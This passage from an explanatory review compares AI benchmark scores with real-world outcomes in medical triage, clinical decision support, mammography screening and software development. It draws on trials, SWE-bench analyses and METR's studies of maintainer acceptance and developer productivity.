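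In one extreme case, which involved asthma, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2's count rose from 4 to 25. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An offline test can therefore make a model look much worse than it would be in normal conversation.

The March version of the paper concluded that natural conversation rescues triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn that general claim, because a second experiment went the other way. They took the 60 original case descriptions and ran six models in four formats:

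| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level of care, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The most natural format was now the least accurate, and its under-triage rate almost matched the one Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported. The cases differed from those in the first experiment, which may explain much of the reversal. For the original asthma case without measurements, none of the 12 free-text answers to the patient-style message counted as recommending emergency care.

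The results depend heavily on how free-text answers are converted to letters. For diabetic ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. Two language models acting as judges had to score only the main recommendation, and they often scored this advice as C. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was scored C. A doctor reviewed 23 of the free-text answers, chosen to include many hard cases, and considered 20 of them safe.

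Whether such an answer is dangerous depends on what the patient does next. A patient who tests their ketones and reports back would probably get clear advice to go to hospital, but one who remembers only "be seen today" might wait for an appointment. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study often failed to use correct suggestions they had received, which supports Ramaswamy's pessimism, but they were using much older models. Neither side of the dispute tested its chatbot with people.

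Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue convincingly that 51.6% is not a stable estimate. They don't show, or claim to show, that ChatGPT Health is safe. In the original data, ChatGPT Health made one error across the main examples for the four emergency cases. That is close to the other models' error rate of 16.7%, but there are far too few responses to settle the matter.

### Trained users

Medical training appears to help people get more from a chatbot. Medical students know which details of a case are worth giving the model, and can often tell whether a suggested diagnosis fits. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, found that those with a language model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the language-model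 group and nobody in the control group got the diagnosis right.

But trained users don't always benefit. Bean and colleagues cite research in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe a trial that followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, treated the patients. For about half of the officers, chosen at random, a language model automatically checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes.

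Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

Officers with the model wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the model reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large harm than against a modest benefit. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, so good advice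 can prevent few failures. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and had no more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026). Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Because the trial compared two ways of screening, it shows that the software helped radiologists, but not how closely the software's accuracy alone would have predicted the improvement.

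Mammography avoids both losses in Bean's trial. The software receives an X-ray rather than a worried person's description of their symptoms, so nobody can leave out an important one. Its output goes to a radiologist, who can check it against the same image. The task is also narrow, and screening follows a fixed routine, so radiologists don't have to decide when to consult the software or what to ask it.

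AI accuracy doesn't always carry over into use, even when the task is narrow and the users are experts. Bean and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. The Kenyan officers had a fixed workflow in which the model checked their notes automatically, and they still disregarded much of its advice. These trials differ in so many ways that we can't tell from them which feature of the Swedish programme made the difference. Giving the same chatbot and the same cases to nurses and to members of the public would at least isolate the effect of training.

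## Coding: benchmark scores, accepted changes and developers' time

Programmers can check an AI's work more easily than patients can, because they can run the code it writes. Researchers have measured whether AI-written code passes automated tests, whether a project's maintainers would accept it, and whether developers finish sooner with AI. Under ISO/IEC 9126, the time developers need is a measure of productivity, which is part of quality in use.

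As of late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most published comparisons used models that could not do this, so their dates matter.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench is a widely used coding benchmark built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. These projects track bugs and requests as "issues" on the website GitHub. Developers submit fixes as pull requests, and each project's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the main code. Each problem in the benchmark pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it.

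OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark software then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

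These tests can reject good patches. In one problem, they import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another, the issue describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three.

OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Experts had already screened this version of the benchmark, but the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems they reviewed, or about 82. These make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

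Models had also been trained on some of the answers. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter that was not in the issue. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

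OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that an incomplete fix can pass. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% score must come from broken ones.

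Even perfect tests of this kind would check only what the code does. Maintainers also care about the patch's internal properties, such as whether other people can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it changes more than it needs to.

### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench Verified scores with maintainers' judgments. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed patches for 95 issues. Five models had written the patches, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

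The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ in what they will accept, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model's raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. METR's figures imply that about 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or 31% after the adjustment. The maintainers rejected roughly 63% of the patches that passed, compared with 32% of the human-written ones.

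The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that figure may reflect the reviewer's strictness as much as the project's standards.

The maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: some didn't properly fix the issue, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also judged more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models. Some of the complaints were about more than minor style problems. Even when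 METR counted a patch as successful if maintainers considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the patch. Better instructions might also have prevented some of the rejections.

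A newer benchmark is meant to include the maintainers' standards in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks whose grading criteria come from maintainers of the projects involved. The researchers work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. In one task, the model has to replace a program's warning messages with calls to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but the patch failed because the message would be split in two if someone later changed where the function sends warnings.

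Opus 4.8 had the best results in June 2026, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50. Because the score varies so much with the choice of tasks, a company can learn little from it about performance on its own work unless it knows which of these tasks that work resembles.

### The slowdown of early 2025

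A developer can save time by correcting a patch that no maintainer would merge, or lose time by checking a good one too carefully. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run at METR between February and June 2025 to measure the net effect on developers' time.

Sixteen developers listed real issues from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 issues, which took two hours each on average.

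| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the trial is fairly good evidence of a slowdown, but the size of the slowdown is very uncertain.

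Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and relied on unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. Finally, the models were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, where several of these conditions are absent.

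The developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. People in the medical trial likewise rated a chatbot favourably although it hadn't helped them, but the developers were experts who had spent many hours on the tasks.

### Why the follow-up couldn't give a clear answer

The often-quoted 19% figure describes tools that developers have since replaced. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for ten developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

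METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Withholding a few such tasks could hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours alone and two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is zero.

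METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from spending half their time working more slowly without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was prohibited. Others worked on something else while a coding agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 6% speedup overall, and about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour large effects. Some selection affected the first trial too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The slowdown may therefore have been smaller across all of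 the developers' work.

Time saved also differs from value gained. If someone uses AI to build a tool in one hour instead of ten, they save nine hours only if they would have built it anyway. METR (2026) therefore asked AI users about speed and value separately in its May survey, but warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

### More code, slightly more software

Large field studies don't depend on persuading developers to give up AI, but they need a suitable comparison group. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 to compare each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools were versions of GitHub Copilot, Claude and Codex, ranging from autocomplete to unsupervised agents.

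| Measure | Level after adopting all the tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Measured by lines of code, developers had become 17 times as productive, but they released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them.

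Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to stages of work that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

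where A is the amount of code from the earlier stage and H is the human effort available to review and finish it. Both start at 1. Doubling A raises Y to about 1.21. Making A infinite raises it only to 1.26, because the same people still have to deal with all the code.

The comparison isn't randomized, and developers may adopt a tool when they are about to start a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same analysis on tools without AI. They had little direct information about software quality, so a release with fewer defects would count the same as one with more.

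*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck at companies. It followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Resolving an issue requires the code to be in use, and the number of issues resolved rose by a small, statistically insignificant amount. The data rule out a rise of more than about 12%.

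Chen and Stratton found no change in how long the average issue should take, which suggests that the firms were not simply taking on bigger issues. They also found that reviews took longer and involved more comments, and that reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision. This is consistent with METR's maintainers rejecting patches that passed the tests. These review measures are the closest that either field study comes to measuring defects, and neither study counts the faults that users later encountered.

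### Right order, wrong benefit

A benchmark that ranks models well may still be poorly calibrated, and METR's merge study shows how large the error can be. METR converted both kinds of result into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Issues passing tests, of 95 | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
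|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first both on the tests and with the maintainers, but the tests overstated its time horizon about sixfold. The tests were less reliable for ranking the models below it, as GPT-5 came second on the tests but joint last in the maintainers' decisions. The rank correlation between the time horizons based on the tests and those based on the maintainers' decisions is about 0.46. METR cautions that the horizons are rough because SWE-bench has few very short or very long tasks.

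The benefit can even have the opposite sign, because a benchmark score cannot fall below zero but the time a developer saves can. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes alone. Prompting a model and checking its patch takes 20 minutes, and if the patch is unusable the developer starts again. With a success rate of p, the expected time is

20 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes.

This comes to about 46 minutes, a saving of 23%, if the success rate is 56%, the average share of attempts that passed the tests in METR's study. It comes to about 61 minutes if the rate is 31%, the adjusted share that maintainers would merge, so the developer is slightly worse off. The developer breaks even at a success rate of one in three. A benchmark could correctly rank a model that succeeds 30% of the time above one that succeeds 20% of the time, but the developer would lose time using either.

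Real developers can repair a faulty patch or decide not to use AI, so this calculation doesn't explain the 19% slowdown. But it shows why the slowdown was compatible with the benchmark scores of early 2025, when the best models solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

The developers' forecasts in Becker and colleagues' trial had the same weakness. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so the developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, but they were wrong about whether AI would help.

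### How far better models close the gap

Developers who use current models often say that these results are out of date, and they are probably right about the slowdown. The ten developers who took part in both METR experiments went from a slowdown to an estimated 18% time saving in less than a year, and the second experiment probably left out the tasks where AI helped most.

Models have improved a lot since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, each using a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had to do the assigned task, participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model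 helped compared with having none, and it covered only one task.

Maintainers also appear to be accepting larger contributions. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into its public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated these times, so they are less certain than measured times, but maintainers had accepted the changes.

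It is less clear whether benchmark scores have become a better guide to acceptance. In METR's merge study, the test score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, which would mean the gap between them was widening. That difference was only weakly significant, and it fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that were the best at their release. The study therefore can't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking, even for models up to late 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

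Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Better coding tools have increased the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. With autocomplete and agents together, the increases were 180% and 30%. The percentage increase in releases was more than a quarter of the increase in commits with autocomplete alone, but only a sixth of it when developers also used agents.

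According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the researchers expect AI to ease these bottlenecks as it improves. In the formula above, a model that reviewed code reliably would raise H as well as A, and the limit of 1.26 would no longer apply. In March 2026, agents were still adding to reviewers' work at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study.
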